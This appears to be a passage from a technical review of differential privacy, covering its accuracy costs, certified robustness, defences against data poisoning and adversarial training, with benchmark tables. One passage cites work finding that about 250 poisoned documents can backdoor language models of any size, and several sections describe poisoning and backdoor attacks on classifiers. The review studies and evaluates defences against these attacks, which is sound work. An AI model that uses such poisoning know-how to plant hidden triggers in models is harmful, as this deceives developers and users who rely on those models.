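DP therefore either raises the error on a fixed dataset or increases the data needed to reach a given error. A hospital with 10,000 patient records and no way to get more would see its error rise from 0.01 to 0.097. A company that starts with the same number of records but can collect more would need another 92,000 to keep its error at 0.01. The usual warning that DP lowers accuracy applies to cases like the hospital's, where the amount of data is fixed.

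### Lower bounds

In general, a better algorithm cannot avoid this drop in accuracy. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) proved this for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For any (ε, δ)-DP method, there are datasets on which the average training loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times √d/(nε), up to the point where the bound becomes trivial. Noisy gradient descent matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. If δ must be zero, the minimum excess rises to the order of d/(nε), which is a hundred times as much for 10,000 parameters.

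The proof builds on earlier results about publishing the averages of many columns of a table, which is the same averaging problem. A membership test shows how such averages can reveal who is in the dataset. Suppose 100 people each have a record of 10,000 coordinates, and each coordinate is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. An attacker multiplies someone's record by the published average, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. The score is close to zero for a person outside the dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but a person inside it has contributed to the average, which raises their score by 0.01, or ten standard deviations.

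To hide this difference, the publisher has to add noise until an outsider's score also varies by about 0.01. That takes a noise vector with a length of about 1, as long as the records. In general, the noise needs a length of about √d/n, the same expression as in the lower bound at ε = 1.

A low training loss matters less than a low loss on new data. For convex losses, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, showed that the best achievable excess loss on new data is of the order of

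1/√n + √d/(nε)

The first term is the error that comes from learning from a finite sample, and it is present in ordinary training too. At a fixed ε, the second term is at most a constant times the first as long as d is at most proportional to n. With a million records and a million parameters, the best earlier guarantee was on the order of n^(−1/4), or 0.03, and the new one is on the order of 0.001. However, the basic algorithm needs about a thousand passes through the data in this example, or roughly a million steps with batches of a thousand. Under additional assumptions about the loss, a variant needs only on the order of log n gradients per record, which is about 14 here, up to a constant factor.

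Neural networks do not have convex losses, so neither theorem applies to them directly. They also often have more parameters than training records, and the formula gives the largest drop in accuracy in that case. For ten million parameters and 50,000 records at ε = 1, the privacy term is 0.063 and the sampling term is 0.0045. But the lower bound applies to the hardest datasets, and real ones may be easier.

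*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025), like several other recent papers, analyses small networks directly. In its setting, private training learns the useful pattern in the data only if nε times the signal-to-noise ratio is large enough. Halving ε therefore requires twice as many records or a signal twice as strong.

### A problem no private learner can solve

For some problems, no amount of data is enough for a private learner to be accurate. A threshold classifier labels every number at or above some cut-off +1 and every number below it −1. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, and a non-private learner can learn them easily by choosing any cut-off between the largest example labelled −1 and the smallest labelled +1.

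A private learner must find this gap without letting any single example determine the answer. Over an infinite range of numbers, the gap can be anywhere and arbitrarily narrow, so noise of any fixed size may overshoot it. Alon, Livni and colleagues proved in *Private PAC Learning Implies Finite Littlestone Dimension* (2019) that no DP learner with the usual small δ can learn thresholds on an infinite domain. Robustness has no comparable barrier, since the 2026 theorems give a robust learner for every class of finite VC dimension.

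This result matters little in practice. If there are only N possible numbers, the lower bound on the number of examples grows with log* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to reach 1 or less. For the 2⁶⁴ values that 64 bits can represent, log* N is 5.

### Rare cases and memorisation

The averaging example treats all records alike, but real data contain common and rare cases. Photographs of birds fall into many subgroups, by species and by whether the bird is close up, in foliage or against the sky. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of such subgroups. A few are common and a great many are rare, so even a large training set contains many subgroups with only one example. Feldman mainly considers data in which the label of a lone example is hard to predict from the other examples. A learner can then fit that example only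 by memorising it, meaning that the model labels it correctly if it was in the training data and probably not otherwise.

Memorising the only training example from a subgroup can improve accuracy, because the subgroup may appear again. Nobody knows how common it is. With n training examples, it may make up about 1/n of future inputs, or it may be so rare that it never reappears. A learner that ignores all lone examples therefore loses accuracy on the subgroups that do recur.

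Feldman works this out for n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups under Zipf's law, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. A subgroup that appears once in the data has an expected frequency of about 0.47/n, and these lone examples make up about 17% of the data. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these lone examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

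DP limits how well a model can fit a lone example. Suppose ten training sets differ only in that example's label, with one set for each of the ten classes. Let p(y) be the probability that a model trained on one fixed set predicts class y for the example. Ignoring δ, a model trained on the set where the label is y predicts y with probability at most exp(ε) · p(y). The ten values of p(y) add up to 1, so the average chance of fitting the label across the ten sets is at most exp(ε)/10.

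At ε = 1 this limit is 27%. It rises to 60% at ε ≈ 1.8 and 100% at ε ≈ 2.3, above which it has no effect. The theorem therefore does not rule out memorisation in a ten-class problem at ε = 8, a common choice in practice. At that ε, it would do so only with about 3,000 or more equally likely labels. The limit also loosens quickly as a subgroup gains examples, because the guarantee multiplies ε by the number of records changed together. At ε = 1, the limit is 74% for a subgroup with two examples, and there is no limit for a subgroup with three.

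More data helps here too. In another of Feldman's calculations, with 5,000 subgroups, ten classes and ε ≈ 1.8, privacy adds at least 3.5 percentage points of error with 10,000 examples but only 1.5 points with 50,000. With 25,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, it adds 3.1 points. If one dataset combines 50,000 examples from a large population with 10,000 from a smaller, equally diverse one, privacy adds more than twice as much error for the smaller population. Benchmark experiments have found losses of this kind for small groups.

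How far the theory applies to real data depends on how many rare examples are truly unpredictable. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later identified memorised examples in several image datasets, including ImageNet. Some were mislabelled or odd, while others were correct but atypical. Removing the memorised examples from training significantly reduced accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps because models can combine memorised rare features in new ways. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical datasets. A model that has already learned about rare species from public data would also have less to memorise.

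Feldman's theorem covers every DP method but does not describe what happens during training. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses DP-SGD on a two-layer network. In this model, clipping shrinks each update that would help the network memorise a rare pattern, and the added noise disturbs what the network has already memorised. The paper proves that test error is significantly larger on rare examples than on the data as a whole, and experiments on synthetic data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 confirmed this.

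### When private training generalises better

Memorisation can also be harmful, and then the noise in private training may help. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) constructed such a case in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*. A two-layer network has to predict the class of inputs that each have two parts. One part is a fixed signal vector, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the class, and the other is random noise that differs for every input.

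Ordinary gradient descent memorises the random parts. Its training loss falls to nearly zero, but its test error is at least 11%. The private version, which adds noise to every gradient and stops early, has a test error of at most 1%.

The difference comes from the network's activation function, which is nearly flat close to zero and linear above a small threshold. A pattern that has not crossed the threshold produces only tiny gradients, so the network hardly learns it. In ordinary training, the random parts cross first, and the network fits the training set before it learns the signal. The noise in private training pushes some of the network's filters across the threshold for the signal as well, and the network then learns the signal much faster.

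The theorem needs a signal that is too weak for ordinary training to find but strong enough for private training. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this means that with 1,000 examples the random part must be between about 10 and 32 times as long as the signal. (The lower figure depends on the shape of the activation function.) Shi and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 examples:

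| Length of random part relative to signal | Accuracy of ordinary training | Accuracy of private training |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 13 | 95% | 100% |
| 22 | 75% | 95% |

Several of the assumptions favour private training. Every example contains the same signal, so there are no rare subgroups, and the random part is useless for predicting new inputs. Memorisation therefore has no benefit that private training could lose. The algorithm also uses the whole dataset at every step, and because it does not clip gradients, it avoids the bias that clipping causes in DP-SGD.

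The simulations also don't show that high accuracy goes together with strong privacy. With the settings in the last row, the privacy bound that Shi and colleagues prove increases by at least 0.15 with every training step, so after 100 steps the guarantee is no stronger than ε = 15. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues on long-tailed data as evidence that DP-SGD can improve generalisation on such data, but that paper found the opposite.

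A privacy requirement cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because a developer without one can run the same noisy algorithm. The result shows only that private training can be more accurate than a particular non-private method that overfits. A developer who sees such an improvement should check whether other ways of preventing overfitting would improve accuracy as much or more.

### How much noise DP-SGD needs

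The lower bounds for convex losses apply to every private algorithm. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, January 2026) gives a limit specific to DP-SGD. It concerns the noise multiplier σ, the standard deviation of the noise relative to the clipping threshold C.

The analysis covers one pass through the data in M updates. The attacker sees every noisy update, knows the gradients of all records except one, and wants to find out whether that record was in the data. Subtracting everything known leaves the attacker with M numbers, one for each update. These numbers are noise with a standard deviation of 1, but if the record was in the data, one of them is higher by 1/σ, and the attacker does not know which.

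The simplest test is to look at the largest number. The largest of M noise values is typically no more than about √(2 ln M), so a shift greater than this usually stands out. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M), or the attacker does much better than chance. For one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold for σ is 0.29. Below it, the attacker can keep the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate to about 0.56, whereas guessing gives 1. The threshold falls very slowly as M grows, and is still 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images in batches of 256.

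The theorem sets only a weak limit on ε. In this example, it implies that a σ below 0.29 cannot give an ε below about 0.95, but developers who want strong privacy already use much more noise. (The accounting example from Abadi and colleagues had σ = 4.) A more exact calculation, also for CIFAR-10, shows that little privacy remains at the threshold itself, where ε is at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25.

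Ertan and van Dijk then trained networks with σ exactly at the threshold. For a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, after 25 passes, they report:

| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

These losses are large for so little privacy, but smaller losses are achievable. The researchers tuned the training settings, except the clipping threshold, for ordinary training and reused them for private training. They say they were not trying to reach the highest possible accuracy.

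They also argue that a larger dataset does not remove the bottleneck. This is true of σ, the ratio of the noise to the largest contribution of a single record. But the noise in the average gradient is σC/L, where C is that largest contribution and L is the batch size. For a given C, this noise is about 21 times smaller with batches of 4,096 than with batches of 128, which reduces the loss of accuracy from 39 points to 6. The model with the largest batches is poor even without noise, because it gets only about 300 updates in 25 passes through the data. A larger dataset would allow both large batches and many updates, so the theorem does not rule out using more data to recover accuracy.

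The theorem covers a single pass and an attacker who sees every update. It does not show how much someone could learn from the finished model alone, and it does not apply to private algorithms that work differently from DP-SGD. Ertan and van Dijk say that private learning is still feasible in practice, and they leave open how their bound changes over many passes.

Some DP-SGD programs may need more noise than their developers think. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual privacy proof covers the noisy sum of the gradients, but many programs then divide this sum by a number that depends on the data, such as the actual batch size. Adding one record to a batch of 1,000 makes the noise in the result about 0.1% smaller. With ten million parameters, an attacker who knows the other gradients can measure the noise level to within about 0.02%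 and so detect the change. Wang and colleagues found more leakage than the usual proof allows in all four implementations they audited. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance avoids this leak.

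## What differential privacy itself contributes to robustness

Private training applies the DP inequality to the records of a training set, which limits how much a few poisoned examples can change the model. The same inequality can also apply to a single test image, with its pixels as the records. A classifier that satisfies DP in this sense resists adversarial examples because its scores barely change when someone alters the image slightly. This guarantee neither implies nor follows from the one against poisoning.

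### Noise at prediction time

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, which adds random noise to an image, or to the output of the network's first layer, each time the network classifies the image. The network gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and PixelDP picks the class with the highest average score over many draws of the noise.

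The radius ρ here limits the length of the alteration v, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so with ρ = 1 an attacker can change one value from 0 (black) to 1 (white) or a hundred values by 0.1 each.

Let E[Aₖ(x)] be the average score of class k on image x, and suppose the noise makes the scores (ε, δ)-DP for every v of length up to ρ. The average of a number between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve Pr[score > t] as t runs from 0 to 1. The DP inequality holds at every t, so it also holds for the average:

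E[Aₖ(x)] ≤ exp(ε) · E[Aₖ(x + v)] + δ

The attack therefore cannot push the top class below (E[A₁(x)] − δ)/exp(ε). With x and x + v exchanged, the same inequality shows that the runner-up cannot rise above exp(ε) · E[A₂(x)] + δ. The prediction stays the same if the first number is larger than the second, which happens when

E[A₁(x)] > exp(2ε) · E[A₂(x)] + (1 + exp(ε)) · δ

Lecuyer and colleagues trained their networks with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. If the top class scores 0.95 and the runner-up 0.05, no attack within the radius can bring the top class below 0.33 or the runner-up above 0.19, so the prediction is guaranteed not to change. With scores of 0.85 and 0.15, the limits are 0.29 and 0.46, so the prediction is not guaranteed. If the runner-up has all the remaining score, the top class needs at least 0.903 for the guarantee to hold.

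The certificate holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and can certify, is therefore a lower limit on accuracy under attack, while a test with PGD gives only an upper limit. The only uncertainty is in estimating the averages, and more draws reduce it. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 draws to certify a prediction, which took 42 times as long as an ordinary prediction. Training took about 1.5% longer, a much smaller increase than adversarial training requires.

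### From PixelDP to randomized smoothing

The DP inequality covers every kind of noise, so it understates the protection that normally distributed noise gives. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced it with an exact calculation. Suppose a classifier picks the right class with probability p when normal noise of standard deviation s is added to every pixel value. Among all classifiers with this p, the easiest to fool has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attack. An attack of length r lowers its probability of picking the right class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half when r is less than s · Φ⁻¹(p), so every classifier with this p still picks the right class more than half the time under any attack shorter than that.

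At p = 0.903, the certified radius is 1.3s. With the same noise and the best choice of ε and δ, the PixelDP condition gives only about 0.4s. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius than theirs from these probabilities alone. They gave the technique a new name because their proof no longer uses DP.

Noise large enough to drown out an attack also hides some of the image. If the noise goes directly into the image, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 require a standard deviation of 2.5ρ in every pixel value. For ρ = 0.1 that is a quarter of the whole brightness range. Lecuyer and colleagues report the following clean accuracies (ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes):

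| Dataset | No defence | Noise for ρ = 0.1 | Noise for ρ = 0.3 | Noise for ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 70.9% | 44.3% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 93.1% | 79.6% | 28.2% |
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 11% |

Cohen and colleagues' tighter proof allowed robustness to be certified at much larger radii. On ImageNet, the PixelDP network had 57.7% clean accuracy and 40% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.2. Cohen and colleagues' network had about the same clean accuracy, 57%, and 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, although the two groups used different networks. At a radius of 3, their best certified accuracy was 12%, with 44% clean accuracy.

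These radii are small compared with the usual attack on CIFAR-10, which may change each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 and so can make a change of length 1.74. Lecuyer and colleagues found their network clearly less robust than the adversarially trained one from Mądry's group against attacks that limit only the largest change to any pixel value. At a limit of 0.06, their network's accuracy was 0%, while Mądry's network still had 22%. Against attacks limited by length, the two networks were about equally robust up to a radius of 1.2. Their clean accuracy was also nearly the same (87.0% and 87.3%).

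The noise in a PixelDP model hides small differences between test images, but the model can still memorise any training record. Lecuyer and colleagues state that PixelDP "does not ensure DP of training data". Conversely, a model trained with DP-SGD has no certified radius, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is easier or harder to fool than an ordinary model.

### Group privacy and poisoned records

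Against data poisoning, the relevant guarantee is DP in training. The definition covers one added record, but an attacker may add several. Let d₀ be the clean training set and dₖ the same set with k poisoned records. To compare them, add the records one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. After two records,

Pr[M(d₂) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · (exp(ε) · Pr[M(d₀) ∈ S] + δ) + δ

After k records, the ε terms have multiplied to exp(kε), and the δ terms add up to a geometric series:

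Pr[M(dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ exp(kε) · Pr[M(d₀) ∈ S] + δ · (exp(kε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1)

This is group privacy. The training procedure is still DP for groups of k records, but with a budget of kε and a much larger δ. (An attacker who replaces records uses up two steps for each, one to remove it and one to add the new one.)

Take δ = 0.00001 and ε = 2, the budget Google reports for its privately trained language model VaultGemma. Suppose training on clean data would produce a model with a particular fault 0.1% of the time.

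| Poisoned records | Factor exp(kε) | δ for the group | Highest possible chance of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00001 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.00063 | 40% |
| 250 | 1.4 × 10²¹⁷ | more than 1 | no limit |

The guarantee is useful against one record, weak against three, and meaningless against four or more. The last row matters because Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

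To limit the combined effect of 250 documents to the factor of 7.4 that applies to one document at ε = 2, a developer would need ε = 0.008. In the private average from the theory of DP, the privacy error is proportional to 1/(nε), so keeping it the same would take 250 times as many records. A larger training set does not strengthen the guarantee at a fixed ε, but it does reduce the accuracy lost by choosing a smaller ε. Since the number of documents the attacker needs hardly grows with the training set, protection against 250 of them should reduce accuracy less as training sets grow. The values of ε that developers use now are still far too large to provide that protection.

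### Tests of private training against poisoning

Even when the bound guarantees nothing, private training might resist attacks in practice, because the proof covers the worst possible attack on the worst possible dataset.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) states the bound in terms of the attacker's goal, which is to minimize a non-negative measure of how far the trained model is from the one they want. If δ = 0, changing k records cannot bring the expected value of this measure below exp(−kε) times its value on clean data. At ε = 0.1, the attacker must change at least 7 records to halve it and at least 47 to cut it to a hundredth. At ε = 2, one record may be enough to halve it and three to cut it to a hundredth.

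Ma and colleagues then attacked two simple private methods, which add noise either to the training objective or to the finished parameters. On a set of 317 points at ε = 0.1, changing ten records did not significantly reduce the attacker's loss (lower is better for the attacker), although the bound would have allowed a cut of 63%. The attacks worked when they changed more records. On a dataset of 1,598 wines at ε = 1, changing 100 records substantially reduced the loss for an attack meant to make a poor wine look excellent. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks fell short of the bound either because the bound does not depend on how the learner works and so may be too pessimistic, or because the attacks may have been too weak.

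*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) examines DP-SGD as a defense against data poisoning. The researchers noticed that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones. Clipping would shrink those gradients, so they varied clipping and noise separately. In the targeted attacks, the attacker tries to get one particular test input misclassified by slipping poisoned examples into the data when the developer retrains the model. Purchase-100 is a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, and the last column gives the accuracy loss as a share of the model's original accuracy.

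| Attack | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, one poison | None | 47% | – |
| | Clipping | 9% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, one poison | None | 50% | – |
| | Clipping | 21% | 48% |
| | Clipping and noise | 21% | 15% |
| Purchase-100, several poisons | None | 100% | – |
| | Clipping | over 94% | 1% |
| | Clipping and noise | 7% | 75% |

Clipping alone, which gives no DP guarantee, stopped most attacks that used a single poisoned example. An attacker with several poisoned examples can get around it, because clipping limits each gradient but not their sum. With the tightest clipping, attackers needed 5.4 poisoned examples on average instead of 1.1, but they still nearly always succeeded. Only heavy noise stopped them, and it made the model nearly useless.

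Hong and colleagues also tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. When the attacker added randomly mislabelled images equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise gave no further benefit. Neither clipping nor noise helped against a stronger attack. That attack used 3,970 copies of a single image, so a check for duplicates would have exposed it.

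In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue that the protection comes from clipping rather than from DP. To separate the two, they used a private form of logistic regression that adds noise to the training objective and does no clipping. The attacker replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of a target image. A vulnerability score of 0 means that the defence fully undoes the attack, and 1 means that it does no better than ordinary training. On handwritten 3s and 5s, the median score rose as privacy got stronger, from 9 at ε = 2 to 17 at ε = 1 and 27 at ε = 0.5. Accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 97%, 95% and 91% respectively.

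The score counts all the error on the target, including what the privacy noise would cause without any attacker. Ma and colleagues had compared poisoned private models with clean private ones, which shows only that poison changes a private model little. Someone deciding whether to adopt DP as a defence needs a comparison with ordinary training, because DP doesn't protect a target that the private model already misclassifies without poison. Oprea and Jagielski also found that the images most vulnerable to poisoning were the ones private training most often misclassified, with a correlation of −0.83 between poisoning error and private accuracy. This fits Feldman's theory of rare examples, since a model depends most on individual records when it has few similar ones.

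Clipping without noise did better, but not reliably. At three clipping thresholds, it beat ordinary training on 45%, 60% and 50% of the targets, while accuracy fell from 95.7% to between 93.0% and 95.3%. So both studies of clipping found that it gives some protection with a modest loss of accuracy, but neither found that the noise needed for a strong privacy guarantee is a good way to stop poisoning.

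Group privacy can also be used in reverse, to infer a lower bound on ε from the effect of a poisoning attack. If an attacker can raise the probability of some outcome from 1% to 20% by adding one record, the true ε must be at least about 3 (ignoring δ), even if the developer's proof gives a smaller value. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoning attacks in this way to investigate whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its proof guarantees.

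### Adversarial training against poisoned data

Adversarial training can also be turned on poisoned data. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, did this by running a poisoning attack inside every training step:

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison, about three quarters of it, and images to serve as targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
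3. Alter the first group slightly, in five steps, so that training on it would push the model towards the wrong label.
4. Train on the whole batch with its original labels.

The model thus learns to classify the targets correctly even when the rest of the batch pushes it toward misclassifying them. Geiping and colleagues compared defences on a CIFAR-10 network whose last layer the developer retrains on new data. The attacker could alter 1% of the images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels.

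| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| DP-SGD, most noise tried | 85% | 69.8% | 8 minutes |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ρ = 8 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Adversarial training on poisons | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |
| Filtering out suspicious images | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |

Ordinary adversarial training, which is designed for altered test inputs, also stopped the poisoning, but it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. The version that trains on poisons lowered it by 3. DP-SGD was the worst at both stopping the poisoning and preserving accuracy, and it used so little noise (0.01) that it probably gave no useful privacy guarantee either. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 5% and 10% is not meaningful.

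Filtering looks best here, but the researchers gave the filter the exact number of poisoned images, and this attack clusters those images together, which makes them easier to filter out. With the same filter, a backdoor attack that put a small patch on 5% of the training images succeeded 69% to 84% of the time, depending on the patch, about as often as with no defence. Pasting patches from other images during training reduced the success rate to about 26%, and clean accuracy stayed at 91%. With DP-SGD, the success rate fell from 70% to 50% when the patch was random noise, but rose from 80% to 94% when it was a logo.

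*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) suggests that adversarial training can also reveal poisoned data. When 5% of the training data carried a backdoor, an ordinary network had 1% training error, while an adversarially trained network had 7%, rising to 13% under attack. High training error under attack may therefore be a sign that some of the data is poisoned.

### Private and robust estimation

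Robustness and privacy are much more closely connected in classical statistics than in these experiments. A robust estimator stays accurate when someone corrupts a fraction τ of the records. Dwork and Lei observed in 2009 that private algorithms are robust in this sense, and gave a general method for making robust ones private. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) reports that this method typically gives an error about 1/ε times larger than necessary, and presents a conversion that avoids this loss.

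For every possible answer t, the mechanism counts how many records someone would have to change before the robust estimator gave t. It then chooses an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(−ε · count/2). Changing one record changes every count by at most 1, so the mechanism satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0.

Suppose the estimator is the median salary in a large company and ε = 1. An answer that takes 20 changed salaries to produce is only about 0.00005 times as likely as the true median, so the private answer will almost certainly be close to the true median. The procedure would not work for the average, because changing a single salary can move the average to any value. Every answer would then take about one change to produce, and the procedure would choose almost at random.

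Asi and colleagues prove that, in general, the private version of a robust estimator is about as accurate, up to logarithmic factors, as the robust estimator is when a fraction d/(nε) of the records is corrupt. Here d is the number of quantities to estimate. With n = 10,000 records and ε = 1, estimating a single quantity requires robustness to only a few corrupt records, while estimating a thousand requires robustness to 10% of the data or more. In low dimensions, the best private and the best robust estimators have essentially the same error, so privacy reduces accuracy no more than robustness to about 1/ε corrupt records does. In high dimensions, that equivalence can fail by a factor of up to d.

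DP and robust statistics give different guarantees. DP holds for every dataset, but at a typical ε it protects against only a few changed records. Robust statistics can tolerate corruption of a constant fraction of the records, say 5%, but only if the rest come from a well-behaved distribution. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) adds that a private estimator must be insensitive to ordinary records as well as outliers, while a robust one only needs to be insensitive to outliers.

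The conversion can also take an impractical amount of computation, because it counts the changes needed for every possible answer. Asi and colleagues preserve the robust estimator's accuracy but not its speed. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, independently found the same conversion and made it run in polynomial time for some problems, including estimating the mean and covariance of high-dimensional normally distributed data. Their algorithms are private and also withstand a nearly optimal fraction of corrupt records. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the result to properties of the dataset itself, such as its own average, where no sampling error masks the accuracy lost to privacy.

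These theorems concern corrupt training records, so they do not imply that an adversarially trained classifier is private. They also cover means, covariances and regressions, not deep networks. For deep networks, clipping is the closest technique in use to a robust estimator inside a private algorithm, and the experiments with several poisons show that an attacker can easily get around it.

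## Benchmark experiments on adversarial training

Benchmark experiments suggest that networks have low robust accuracy both because they are trained on too few images and because the training method uses those images inefficiently. Since 2017, researchers have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 45% to 75%, mostly with more images, larger networks and longer training. The extra images also restored most of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

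Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of ρ = 8 brightness levels. Most of the networks are WideResNets, image classifiers named by their depth and width. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, long training rarely harms test accuracy, so developers usually train for as long as they can afford. Adversarial training is different, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy throughout. The run cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) after 100 and after 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8%. From then on it fell, ending at 48.6%, while the robust loss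 on the training images went on improving. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting, and found it on every dataset they tried. (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

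The simplest remedy is early stopping: setting some images aside and keeping the version of the network that is most accurate on them under attack. This takes almost no data. With 1,000 images set aside, a smaller network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best version chosen in hindsight.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress that other researchers had reported. TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues based on their split of robust error, trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar predictions on altered copies. Its reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which appeared to be a substantial advance on plain adversarial training, came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point,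 reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from new algorithms.

They also tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting, including penalties on large parameters, masking part of each image, and blending pairs of images. None did significantly better than early stopping. Only adding 500,000 unlabelled images did, raising the best robust accuracy from about 53% to 59.8%. Some of the apparent need for data therefore came from training for too long, but new images still helped after early stopping had fixed that.

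### Unlabelled images

Unlabeled images are easier to collect than labeled ones, because labeling takes human work. A robust network's prediction must stay the same everywhere within ρ of an image, and checking whether it changes doesn't require a label. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*) and Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*) independently used this idea in 2019. The basic method has three steps.

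1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled images.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

Both groups proved that this works in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues showed that one labelled input and on the order of ρ²√d unlabelled ones are enough for 99% robust accuracy. The averaging classifier needs the same number of inputs, up to a constant factor, when all of them are labelled. In the worked example with 10,000 coordinates, a classifier trained on one labelled input will almost certainly label the next nine correctly, so averaging them works as well as if a person had labelled them.

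Carmon and colleagues' guarantee holds even if the first classifier guesses wrong on up to a third of inputs. Each wrong guess flips the sign of one noisy copy of θ, which cancels a correct copy, but most copies are correct. With enough inputs, the noise averages out and the remainder points along θ. The guarantee requires 72 times as many inputs as the corresponding guarantee with true labels, though this factor does not grow with d. If half the unlabelled inputs are irrelevant to the task, the guarantee requires four times as many in total.

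Experiments on real images bear this out. SVHN comes with 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, so Carmon and colleagues could compare guessed labels with true ones, here at ρ = 4:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core images only | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| Core images, extra images with guessed labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| Core images, extra images with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

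On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels on 4,000 training images and hid the labels on another 32,000. Robust accuracy was 32.5% with the labelled images alone, 54.1% with the unlabelled ones added, and 55.5% with all the labels restored. In a separate test, they gave half of the extra images random wrong labels, and robust accuracy fell by less than ten points.

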